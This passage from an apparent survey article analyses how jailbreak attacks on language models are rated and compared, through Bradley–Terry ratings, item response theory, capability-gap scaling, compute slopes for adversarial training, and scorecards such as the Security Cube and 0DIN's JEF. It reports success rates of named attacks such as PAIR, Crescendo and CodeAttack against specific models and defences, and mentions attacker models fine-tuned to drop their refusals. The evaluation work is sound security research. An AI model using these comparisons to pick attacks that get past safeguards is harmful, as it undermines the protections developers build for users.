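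| Adaptive | 15 | 100 | 2 | 100 | 100 | 9 | 44 | 59.2 |
| DSN | 15 | 93 | 97 | 30 | 94 | 13 | 2 | 54.8 |
| SequentialBreak | 36 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 60 | 92.5 |
| CodeAttack | 36 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 24 | 86.7 |
| DevMode | 5 | 99 | 9 | 59 | 64 | 0 | 0 | 38.5 |
| Plain request | 5 | 58 | 4 | 16 | 46 | 7 | 5 | 22.7 |

Adaptive and DSN have similar averages but nearly opposite results on the two Llama models. In Elo terms, DSN is about 1,280 points stronger on Llama 2, and Adaptive is about 1,070 points stronger on Llama 3. (A rate of 100% has infinite log-odds, so this calculation counts it as 99.5%.) Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these four results gives the following predictions:

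| | Llama 2, observed | Llama 2, predicted | Llama 3, observed | Llama 3, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 2% | 43% | 100% | 59% |
| DSN | 97% | 56% | 30% | 71% |

Every prediction misses by 41 points, far more than chance could explain with 100 goals. The fitted ratings rank DSN as the stronger attack on both models and Llama 2 as the safer model under both attacks, but each ranking holds in only one of the two cases.

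A single rating would hide how much the ranking depends on the choice of models. Adaptive leads DSN by 70.6% to 46.4% on average when Llama 2 is excluded, but trails it by 51.0% to 59.8% when Llama 3 is excluded instead. A single rating would also hide the benefit of having both attacks. An attacker who can try both has a success rate of at least 97% on Llama 2 and 100% on Llama 3, although neither attack averages above 60% across all the models.

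Luo and Han classify Adaptive and DSN as transferable attacks. Developers optimise such attacks on a model whose internals they can read, then reuse them on other models. This may explain the reversal, since optimisation can exploit a peculiarity of the first model that other models lack.

DevMode, a template built around a fictional persona, violates the assumption in another way. Compared with the plain request, DevMode raised the success rate from 58% to 99% on Vicuna but lowered it from 7% to zero on GPT-4o. Luo and Han suspect that developers have trained newer models to refuse well-known personas. If so, an attack's rating goes out of date as developers learn about the attack.

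Some attacks behave as the formula assumes. SequentialBreak matched or beat CodeAttack on every model except Llama 2, where it trailed by only three points. But so many success rates were near 100% that the results on four of the six models barely distinguish the two attacks.

Newer tests also give mixed results. In FAR.AI's leaderboard data, Timm and colleagues found that some jailbreak techniques worked broadly, while the effect of others varied by model and domain. In the prompt-injection competition described by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks that had worked on the most robust models also worked on other models 44–81% of the time, whereas those that had worked on vulnerable models rarely worked on more robust ones. A single scale of resistance predicts this pattern, although Dziemian and colleagues suspect that weak and strong models fail in different ways.

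An analyst can keep the ratings and add a term for each departure from them:

$$\text{logit}(p_{ij})=A_i-D_j+\gamma_{ij}.$$

With a separate $\gamma$ for every pair, the formula fits any table perfectly and predicts nothing new, so the $\gamma$ terms need some structure. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) adds structure by letting the effect of an attack technique differ between English and Spanish, and the effect of language differ between models and between text and mixed-media prompts.

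### Joint estimates from item response theory

Examiners face a similar problem when students sit different papers. They solve it with item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student together. In the 2026 studies that apply it to AI safety, the models are the students, the prompts are the questions and a safe response is a correct answer. The usual formula is

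$$P(\text{safe response})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_m-b_j)}}.$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the resistance of model $m$, and the difficulty $b_j$ of prompt $j$ is the resistance at which half of responses are safe. The discrimination $a_j$ measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. If every prompt has the same discrimination, the formula becomes the Rasch model, which is the Bradley–Terry formula with prompts in place of attacks.

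Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, come closest to applying the method to jailbreaks. They collected the responses of 79 models to 2,622 prompts, nearly all adversarial, and fitted a Rasch model to 50 of the models at a time. They then estimated the overall attack success rate of each remaining model from a few of its responses. With five prompts, the estimates were off by 12.5 percentage points on average. The error fell to 10.8 points when they also used the raw success rate on those prompts and the similarity of the model's answers to those of models they had already tested.

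A single resistance rating is therefore useful for estimating a model's average. This is easier than predicting which attack will work, because reversals like the one between Adaptive and DSN partly cancel when averaged over thousands of prompts.

Log-odds can also spread out models whose scores bunch together near the top. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fitted the formula with discrimination to six safety benchmarks. On one, a set of 1,000 adversarial conversations written by people, 67 of 77 models gave safe responses more than 95% of the time. Their estimated resistance still ranged from 1.19 to 6.06.

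Some of that spread depends on very few failures. On 1,000 prompts, a model that scores 99.9% failed once and one that scores 99.8% failed twice. Their log-odds differ by about 0.7, as much as those of 50% and 67%, but a single mistake by the judge could produce that difference.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examines whether one resistance rating is enough, using results from 192 models on eight benchmarks that cover harmful requests, over-refusal and truthfulness. Discrimination varied roughly tenfold between prompts within each benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the Rasch model on all eight. A single underlying ability explained 47% of the variation between models' benchmark results, while three abilities, labelled refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Models that did well on HarmBench's harmful requests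 tended to do badly on a test of over-refusal, so a combined safety score can rise just because a model refuses more.

The division into three abilities may partly reflect differences between the judges. Both benchmarks in the "contextual harm" group use string matching, all four in the "refusal strictness" group use a language model as the judge, and the two in the remaining group use other automatic scorers. Rescoring every response with one judge would show how much of the division remains.

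A single resistance scale can't explain the reversal in CASCADE, even if discrimination varies between attacks. As long as every discrimination is positive, a single scale puts any two models in the same order under every attack. The order of Llama 2 and Llama 3 differs between Adaptive and DSN, so explaining the results requires at least two kinds of resistance.

None of these three studies estimates a separate strength for each attack method, because their "questions" are fixed prompts. A fuller model would also include the difficulty of each harmful request. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) includes request difficulty in its analysis of seven safeguards on Vicuna. Safeguards often seemed to fail on the same requests, but in pairs without the guard classifier, 71% of that association disappeared after controlling for how easily each request succeeded with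 no safeguard.

The guard classifier's strength depended on the attacker. It lowered the success rate of an attack that recombines stock sentences from 74% to 3%, but a language model rewriting its own prompts succeeded against it 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that strength is a property of the combination of safeguards, attacker and target.

### Predicting success from the capability gap

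A rating estimated from past attacks can't cover a model that doesn't exist yet. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to predict attack success from the general ability of the attacker and the target. They used language models as attackers and tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs.

Panfilov and colleagues used 22 open models as attackers. Safety-trained models often refuse to write jailbreaks, so the team first fine-tuned each attacker on about 1,500 harmful examples to remove its refusals. The 29 targets included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and reasoning models from OpenAI and Google. All the targets received the same safety instructions, taken from Llama 2.

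The attackers used PAIR, TAP, PAP and Crescendo, which works up to a harmful request over several turns. Each attack had up to 25 tries at each of 50 HarmBench requests. The success rate for a pair is the highest rate any of the four attacks reached, so it describes a fairly strong attacker with a small budget.

Panfilov and colleagues measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering academic subjects from physics to law. Attackers' success rose almost linearly with their scores. It correlated most strongly with scores on social-science subjects such as psychology, perhaps because persuading a model draws on similar skills. The highest success rate that any attacker achieved against a target fell gradually as the target's score approached 62%, the best attacker's score, and rapidly above it.

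To describe this with one curve, Panfilov and colleagues define the capability gap as the difference between the log-odds of the attacker's score $a$ and the target's score $t$:

$$\delta=\text{logit}(a)-\text{logit}(t), \qquad \text{logit}(\text{ASR})=k\delta+b.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with exam scores in place of estimated ratings. The attack rating is $k\,\text{logit}(a)$ and the defence rating is $k\,\text{logit}(t)-b$. Panfilov and colleagues fitted a separate line for each target. The median line has $k=1.73$ and $b=-0.79$, which gives a 31% success rate when attacker and target have equal scores. The success rate reaches 50% when the logit of the attacker's score is about 0.46 higher than the target's.

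Targets with similar exam scores could differ a lot in resistance. All three sizes of Llama 2 and the 8B version of Llama 3 resisted even much stronger attackers, and Panfilov and colleagues left them out of the median line because they fitted it poorly. With those four excluded, the capability of the remaining 25 targets explained 83% of the variation in the highest success rate against each. Other Llama 3 models followed the curve, but attackers needed a larger capability gap to reach the same success rate. The curve for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models best predicted the results for the closed reasoning models.

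The line also depends on the attack method and the set of requests. TAP succeeded across larger gaps than the other attacks, and ClearHarm, a set of more plainly harmful requests, produced higher success rates and steeper lines. One point on each target's line comes from sending the request once, unmodified. Panfilov and colleagues treat this as an attacker that guesses its exam answers at random. That point lies so far from the others that it can strongly affect the slope.

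### What the curve predicts for human testers

Panfilov and colleagues assume that a human tester would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. Putting this into the median line gives:

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Capability gap | Predicted success of a human tester |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | +1.69 | 89% |
| 80% | +0.79 | 64% |
| 89.8% | 0 | 31% |
| 95% | −0.77 | 11% |
| 98% | −1.72 | 2% |

By this forecast, people will gradually lose the ability to jailbreak models by hand. Panfilov and colleagues expect automated attackers to become the main testing tool and recommend that companies retest existing products whenever someone releases a much stronger open model.

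The forecast relies heavily on the assumption that only the difference in capability between attacker and target matters. None of the attackers scored above 62%, so the data include no attacker near the assumed human level. The formula treats a person attacking a model that scores 95% the same as Qwen2.5 72B, which scores 62%, attacking a model that scores 78%. The forecast is also sensitive to small changes near the top of the exam. Raising the target's score from 95% to 98% cuts predicted success by a factor of nearly five, and a few faulty exam questions could hide or create a three-point difference.

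Exam scores are also a doubtful measure of how well a person attacks. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that a human tester can carry a trick from one request to the next. A tester can also make many more than 25 attempts. People collectively outperformed an automated search in the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, and experts at the UK's AI Security Institute have broken every system they have tested. The forecast is more plausible for an untrained person with a few minutes than for those experts.

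A target's exam score may also partly reflect its developer's effort on safety, because companies that build stronger models often put more work into safety training. The early Llama models support this reading, since heavy safety training made them robust despite low scores. Capability alone does not bring robustness, as Nguyen and colleagues found for agents, so a developer shouldn't expect a smarter model to resist attacks without further safety work.

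### Offence and defence as slopes

Capability changes when a developer releases a new model, but attackers and defenders can also apply more compute to existing models. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (FAR.AI, ICML 2025) measured how quickly the attack success rate changes as each side uses more compute.

The researchers used two families of open models. Pythia versions ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 versions from 0.5 to 14 billion. Most of the tests were classification tasks with two possible answers:

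- whether an email is spam;
- whether a film review is positive;
- which of two replies is more helpful;
- which of two replies is less harmful;
- whether two passwords match;
- which of two words is longer.

The Qwen models also faced harmful requests from StrongREJECT. The attacks added a short string of tokens, usually ten, to the end of the text. To avoid mistaking poor ability for poor robustness, an attack counted as a success only if the model had given the right answer, or refused the harmful request, before the attack.

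The log-odds of attack success rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of attack computation. The slope measures how much each doubling of computation raises the log-odds of success.

The defence was adversarial training. In each round, the researchers attacked the current version of the model, added 200 attacks, successful or not, to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. Five rounds lowered attack success from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more computation in total, because each round required more computation.

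A simplified formula combines the two trends. Let $C_A$ be the computation spent on an attack and $C_D$ the computation spent on adversarial training:

$$\text{logit}(\text{ASR})\approx\alpha\ln C_A-\beta\ln C_D+c.$$

To keep the success rate constant when the defender spends more, the attacker has to satisfy

$$\ln C_A=\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\ln C_D+\text{constant}.$$

The ratio $\beta/\alpha$ measures the balance between offence and defence. When both sides double their spending, the success rate stays the same if the ratio is 1 and rises if it is below 1. With made-up values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.6$, if the defender doubles $C_D$, the attacker needs to spend only about 1.5 times as much to keep the same success rate. If both sides double their spending ten times, a success rate of 2% rises to about 25%.

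FAR.AI estimated this ratio by plotting the attack computation needed for a 2% success rate against the computation spent on adversarial training. On the spam task, the slope was below 1 for every Pythia model shown, from 7.6 million to 6.7 billion parameters. Attackers therefore have the advantage if the model stays the same size and both sides keep doubling their computation.

The whole line shifted in the defender's favour for larger models. For the same share of computation spent on adversarial training, an attacker needed a larger share to succeed. Both shares are relative to the computation used to train the original model. All the Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the computation needed for training and for each attack step grows in proportion to model size. Using shares therefore removes most of the effect of larger models needing more computation per query, and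 the remaining shift suggests that attacks on them needed more steps.

If developers keep enlarging their models and the shift continues, attacking could eventually require more compute than defending, even though the slope for each model stays below 1. The paper presents this as a possibility, based on extrapolation from small models. Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On the spam task, one Pythia model was easier to attack than another with a fiftieth of its parameters.

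The slope also leaves out how often each side has to spend its compute. A developer runs adversarial training once, whereas the attack compute in the study is for a single example. An attacker who wants a thousand successes may have to spend that compute a thousand times, unless one jailbreak can be reused. Attacks can therefore use far more compute in total than the defence even when the slope is below 1.

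Adversarial training helped much less against attacks that differed from those in training. Models trained against a string at the end of a text also resisted strings built by a different method. When the attacker moved the string to 90% of the way through the text, larger models kept most of their robustness and smaller ones kept less. When the string came at the beginning, no model resisted reliably. The slope was even worse for the defender in these tests, and developers seldom know in advance which attack they will face.

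Today's systems differ greatly from the models in these experiments. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' sample includes open models with about a trillion parameters, roughly 70 times as many as the largest model in the FAR.AI study. Current products also write long answers, use tools and have filters around them, while the slopes come from models that sort emails. The FAR.AI researchers chose classifiers because success is unambiguous and even tiny models can do the tasks. They suggest that more efficient adversarial training or extra layers of defence could change the slopes.

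## Combining the measures: the Security Cube and other scorecards

An Elo rating combines many success rates into one number, but it still measures only success. Scorecards also record properties such as cost and consistency. Some list these properties separately, and others add them up.

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, proposes a scorecard called the Security Cube. The paper reviews 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys, and counts 20 that judged attacks only by ASR. The Cube scores attacks, defences and judges on separate scales and has no overall total.

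### What the Cube measures

Besides ASR, an attack gets a score for stability and a count of the tokens and seconds it uses. Three other measures concern how well it works on different models. Transfer is the success rate on one model of prompts written for another. The transfer ratio divides that rate by the success rate on the original model. The concentration index shows whether an attack's success comes from a few models or from many:

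$$\text{CIPA}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_1+\dots+\alpha_N}\right)^2,$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the attack's success rate on the $i$-th of $N$ models. Economists use the same formula to measure whether a few firms dominate a market.

The last attack measure, depth of disruption, compares the model's internal activity on prompts that succeeded and prompts that failed. A large difference could help a developer build a detector. It could also arise because the successful and failed prompts were about different subjects, so it is weak evidence of how an attack works.

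For defences, the Security Cube records the relative reduction in ASR, the change in accuracy on ordinary tasks, and the added tokens, memory and delay. For judges, it records agreement with people and the cost of each verdict. It does not measure a model's baseline capability or the jailbreak tax.

### Thirteen attacks in a different order

Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on ten models from 2023 to 2025, using the 200 goals in HarmBench. These are the results for seven of the attacks:

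| Attack | Average ASR | Concentration | Transfer | Tokens used | Stability (lower is steadier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 66.6% | 0.12 | 32.3% | 5,682 | 0.44 |
| ActorBreaker | 61.4% | 0.11 | 30.6% | 81,789 | 0.15 |
| LLM-Adaptive | 57.7% | 0.16 | 43.4% | 444,005 | 0.03 |
| CodeAttack | 54.6% | 0.11 | 18.0% | 889 | 0.06 |
| PAIR | 50.2% | 0.12 | 28.4% | 74,162 | 0.31 |
| DrAttack | 25.6% | 0.15 | 11.4% | 13,734 | 0.12 |
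| Best-of-N | 18.1% | 0.16 | 4.1% | 28,781 | 0.16 |

ReNeLLM has the highest ASR but the worst stability of the 13 attacks. LLM-Adaptive ranks third by ASR, first by transfer and stability, and last by token efficiency, using about 500 times as many tokens as CodeAttack. Its ASR averages 57.7% across ten models, but it succeeded on at least 91% of goals on six of them and at most 5% on the other four.

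The token counts come from Llama 3 8B, so dividing them by each attack's success rate on that model gives the tokens used per success, if the counts include failed attempts. CodeAttack needs about 1,500, ReNeLLM 8,600, PAIR 200,000 and LLM-Adaptive 458,000. LLM-Adaptive ranks last by this measure, although its ASR of 97% was the highest of the 13 attacks on this model.

An attack can have a high transfer ratio even if its transferred prompts rarely work. DrAttack has the highest ratio, 2.62, but its transferred prompts worked only 11.4% of the time. Its prompts had rarely worked on some of the models they were written for, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2.5%), and dividing by a small success rate gives a large ratio. Xu and colleagues suggest that ratios above 1 occur when an attacker develops prompts on a well-protected model and then uses them on a weaker one.

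### Stability and repeatability

Xu and colleagues define stability as the standard deviation of an attack's success rates across prompts. By this measure, an attack can be as unstable as possible even if rerunning it gives exactly the same results. For example, if an attack always works on half the prompts and never works on the rest, its success rates are all 1 or 0, and their standard deviation is 0.5, the highest possible.

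An attack that works half the time on every prompt has the opposite problem. It scores 0, which counts as perfectly stable, although each try is a coin flip. The two cases are linked by an identity. If $p_i$ is the success rate on the $i$-th of $K$ prompts and $\bar p$ is the average, then

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}(p_i-\bar p)^2+\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i(1-p_i).$$

The left side depends only on the overall ASR. The first term on the right is the spread across prompts, and the second is the unpredictability of repeated tries on the same prompt. So if two attacks have the same ASR, the one with more spread across prompts is more repeatable, but the definition ranks it as less repeatable.

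The published scores seem to measure something else. Xu and colleagues took 12 questions, generated ten attack prompts for each and reported a separate value for every question. Most of these values are 0, 0.30, 0.40, 0.46, 0.49 or 0.50, which are the standard deviations that ten yes-or-no results can have. They correspond to the second term of the identity:

| Hypothetical attack | ASR | Stability as defined | Stability as apparently calculated |
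|---|---|---|---|
| Always works on half the prompts, never on the rest | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Works half the time on every prompt | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Never works | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The second version fits the word "stability" better, but it still rewards an attack that fails consistently. DrAttack scored 0 on nine of the 12 questions. Given its low ASR, many of those zeros probably mean it failed all ten times.

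*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) avoids the confusion by reporting two scores for each prompt. Strength is the average judge score over ten sampled responses, and success is the highest. The first attack in the table would have a strength and success of 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the others. The second would have a strength of about 0.5 and a success of nearly 1 on every prompt.

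### Concentration without success

The concentration index doesn't measure how successful an attack is, because its formula uses only each model's share of the summed success rates. With ten models, an attack that works 1% of the time on each scores 0.10, the lowest possible value, and so does one that works 100% of the time on each.

LLM-Adaptive and Best-of-N both score 0.16 on the index, although LLM-Adaptive has an average ASR of 57.7% and Best-of-N 18.1%. Dividing 1 by the index gives a rough number of models that account for an attack's success, which is about six for both. This describes LLM-Adaptive well but Best-of-N less well, because Best-of-N's ASR never exceeded 43% on any model.

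Xu and colleagues report the index beside the average ASR, and a reader who uses both can tell the two attacks apart. But the 13 index scores range only from 0.11 to 0.16, so the index separates the attacks much less clearly than the success rates it is calculated from.

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a similar measure for the variants of one attack, such as different wordings of a template. Its variant sensitivity is

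$$\text{VSM}=\frac{\text{best ASR}-\text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}.$$

A value of 0 is supposed to mean that the published ASR is representative. But variants with equal ASRs can work on different requests, so the paper adds union coverage, the share of requests on which at least one variant works.

### Five defences and seven judges

Xu and colleagues tested each defence against all 13 attacks on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Averaging their published reductions gives:

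| Defence | Average cut in ASR, Mistral | Average cut in ASR, Llama 3 | Added tokens | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden State Guard | 88% | 92% | 298 | 3.2 s |
| Circuit Breakers | 71% | 77% | 0 | 0.2 s |
| Llama Guard | 69% | 58% | 636 | 0.8 s |
| Aligner | 45% | 39% | 2,279 | 29.7 s |
| SelfReminder | 31% | 91% | 87 | 1.4 s |

Hidden State Guard, which checks the model's internal activity for signs of a jailbreak, cut the success of 11 of the 13 attacks by at least 96% on both models. It did badly against ActorBreaker, which spreads a request over a conversation, and Multijail, which translates it. SelfReminder, which adds safety instructions to the prompt, nearly matched Hidden State Guard on Llama 3 with far less overhead, but it was the weakest of the five defences on Mistral. Xu and colleagues think the reminder works only if the model already has good safety training.

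Aligner, which rewrites the model's answers, was slow and also lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks. The others caused little or no loss.

These attacks were not tailored to the defences. Circuit Breakers does well against them, but it failed on every HarmBench request when Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to it. Xu and colleagues recommend testing defences that read a model's internal activity against attackers who know about them.

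The Cube evaluates judges by comparing the ASR they report with the ASR from human labels. On 300 human-labelled responses, a judge made up of several cooperating language models came within 0.34 percentage points, a net difference of one response. Errors can cancel in this measure, since a judge that misses 30 successes and counts 30 failures as successes has a difference of zero. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* therefore recommends checking individual verdicts as well as totals. Xu and colleagues also report the judge's F1 score, which reflects both kinds of error. It was 0.99, so few errors could have cancelled out. Llama Guard was less accurate than this judge but 47 times as fast.

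### A single weighted score

0DIN runs a bug bounty for jailbreaks and gives each one a score from 0 to 10. The formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* is

$$\text{JEF}=10\times(0.25\,BV+0.15\,BM+0.30\,RT+0.30\,FD).$$

| Component | Meaning | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| $BV$ | Share of companies whose models the jailbreak affects | 0.25 |
| $BM$ | Share of models affected | 0.15 |
| $RT$ | Share of forbidden subjects on which it works | 0.30 |
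| $FD$ | Average quality of the forbidden answers | 0.30 |

In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak scores 6.95 if it affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and produces answers of 80% quality.

0DIN justifies the weights only by saying that affecting several companies matters more than affecting several models from one company. That explains why the weight for companies (0.25) is larger than the weight for models (0.15), but not why either has that value or why quality gets 0.30. The choice of weights can change which jailbreak ranks higher. *Quantifying the Unruly*, the 0DIN post that introduced the score, gives 7.06 to a real jailbreak called Policy Puppetry, slightly more than the example. Policy Puppetry affected more companies, but the quality of its answers averaged only 41%. Moving 0.10 of the weight from companies to quality would reverse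 the order, giving the example 7.15 and Policy Puppetry about 6.5.

Adding the components also lets a high value in one make up for a low value in another. The introductory post counts a model as affected once an answer reaches 20% quality, so a jailbreak that gets answers of only that quality from every model on every subject would score 7.6. A jailbreak that gets complete instructions for a nerve agent from a single model, and works on nothing else, would score about 3.5, though most people would want it fixed first.

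The score depends partly on 0DIN's own settings. Policy Puppetry affected five of seven companies, which counted as 100% because 0DIN caps the number of companies at five. It also affected nine of 15 models, which counted as 90% because 0DIN capped the number of models at ten. 0DIN has since raised the model cap to 31, so the same test results would presumably now give a score of about 6.6.

0DIN presents JEF as a counterpart to CVSS, the standard severity score for software vulnerabilities. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) applied CVSS and three similar systems to 56 attacks on language models and found that scores barely varied between types of attack. JEF's components suit jailbreaks better, but CVSS's success with software doesn't validate JEF's weights.

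JEF has no term for attack cost, number of tries or baseline capability. Without a capability baseline, a low quality score could mean that the jailbreak damaged the answers or that the models could never have answered correctly.

### Two models and three rankings

Weights are unnecessary when the measures combine by arithmetic. By the jailbreak-tax identity, the bypass rate, baseline capability and tax together give the chance that one try produces a useful answer. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, a study of ordinary tasks, divide the price of a try by the chance of a correct answer to get the expected cost of one correct answer. The same division works for jailbreaks:

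$$\text{cost per useful answer}=\frac{\text{price per try}}{\text{bypass rate}\times\text{baseline}\times(1-\text{tax})}.$$

Here are two made-up models, and the first of them again with a filter that halves its bypass rate:

| | Model A | Model B | Model A with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass rate (ASR) | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Baseline capability | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Jailbreak tax | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
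| Useful answers per try | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Price per try | $2.00 | $0.50 | $2.00 |
| Cost per useful answer | $5.56 | $1.85 | $11.11 |

Model B is less safe than model A by ASR and by cost per useful answer, but A is less safe by useful answers per try. A useful answer costs less to get from B because an attacker can make four tries on B for the price of one on A.

The last two rankings apply to different attackers. With $10, an attacker can try five times on A, with an 89% chance of getting a useful answer, or 20 times on B, with a chance above 99%. If both companies suspend accounts after three tries, money no longer matters much, and the attacker succeeds 74% of the time on A and 61% on B.

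The filter doubles the cost of misusing A, from $5.56 to $11.11. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) divide the cost with a defence by the cost without it to get a score called the Defense Robustness Index, so the filter would score 2. Their own defence, which trains a model to reason about the whole conversation before it answers, scored between 3.1 and 122 on Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the attack. The 122 comes from an attack whose success rate on 120 goals fell from 86.7% to 1.7%, or two successes. A third success would have lowered the score to about 80.

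### What the worked example assumes

The cost formula assumes that tries are independent, so an attacker who keeps paying eventually gets a correct answer. That is doubtful for B, because a baseline of 0.30 may mean that B can answer 30% of the questions and will never answer the others correctly. An attacker who needs one particular answer would then have a 70% chance of never getting it from B, however much they pay. Erol and colleagues calculate the cost of each problem separately before averaging, and the cost is infinite for a problem the model can't solve. They keep the average finite by allowing the user to hire a human expert instead.

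The formula also assumes that the attacker can recognise a useful answer without effort. When A doesn't refuse, its answer is useful 72% of the time, compared with 30% for B. An attacker who trusts the first answer is therefore much more likely to get a useful one from A.

Suppose instead that the attacker pays an expert $10 to check each answer that isn't a refusal. On A, half the tries need checking, so the average try costs $2 + 0.5 × $10 = $7, and a useful answer costs $19.44. On B, 90% of tries need checking, and a useful answer costs $35.19. A becomes cheaper to misuse than B once a check costs more than about $1.90. For dangerous biology or chemistry, where a check might require laboratory work, a ranking based on model prices alone could easily be wrong.

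### One score or a profile

A single score is useful when someone has to make a decision. According to *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026), 0DIN receives hundreds of submissions a month and uses JEF to sort them. It can't weigh four separate measures for each one. Timm and colleagues similarly need a threshold, 75% of requests, to decide whether a jailbreak is universal. A company choosing between two models also has to weigh safety against cost, and a published formula at least lets others see and criticise the weights. With a long list of measures, each developer can advertise the one on which its model does best.

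But an explicit score can still be hard to interpret. *DREAM* (2025) ranks AI agents by an overall defence score from 0 to 100, which depends on the severity of successful attacks and on the best and worst totals theoretically possible. Those totals depend on how many steps the tester allows in an attack, so a score of 70 has no fixed meaning outside the test. Cost per useful answer is easier to interpret because it is in dollars and an attacker could, in principle, check it.

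*Expected Harm* (Chen, Tam and colleagues, 2026) combines the severity of a harmful answer with the likelihood that someone will act on it, and assumes that this likelihood falls as acting on the answer becomes more expensive. The resulting score is closer to what a regulator wants to know, but it depends on a guess about how criminals respond to costs. An error in that guess affects the score even if every test result is right.

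*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* argues for reporting compliance, severity, attack cost and sensitivity to settings separately, because a combined score hides what each contributes. The two made-up models support this. A reader can use A's bypass rate, baseline, tax and price to calculate the cost for an attacker with three tries, or for one who pays for checks. But the reader can't recover those four numbers from $5.56 alone, or tell whether a better filter or a price rise caused an increase.

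A developer using a profile can still set thresholds for individual measures. It could require a low bypass rate within three tries and, separately, a low rate of over-refusal, so that a good result on one couldn't make up for a bad result on the other. Similarly, 0DIN accepts a drug or weapons submission to its bounty only if the submission reaches 70% in one of the standard tests, whatever its total JEF score.
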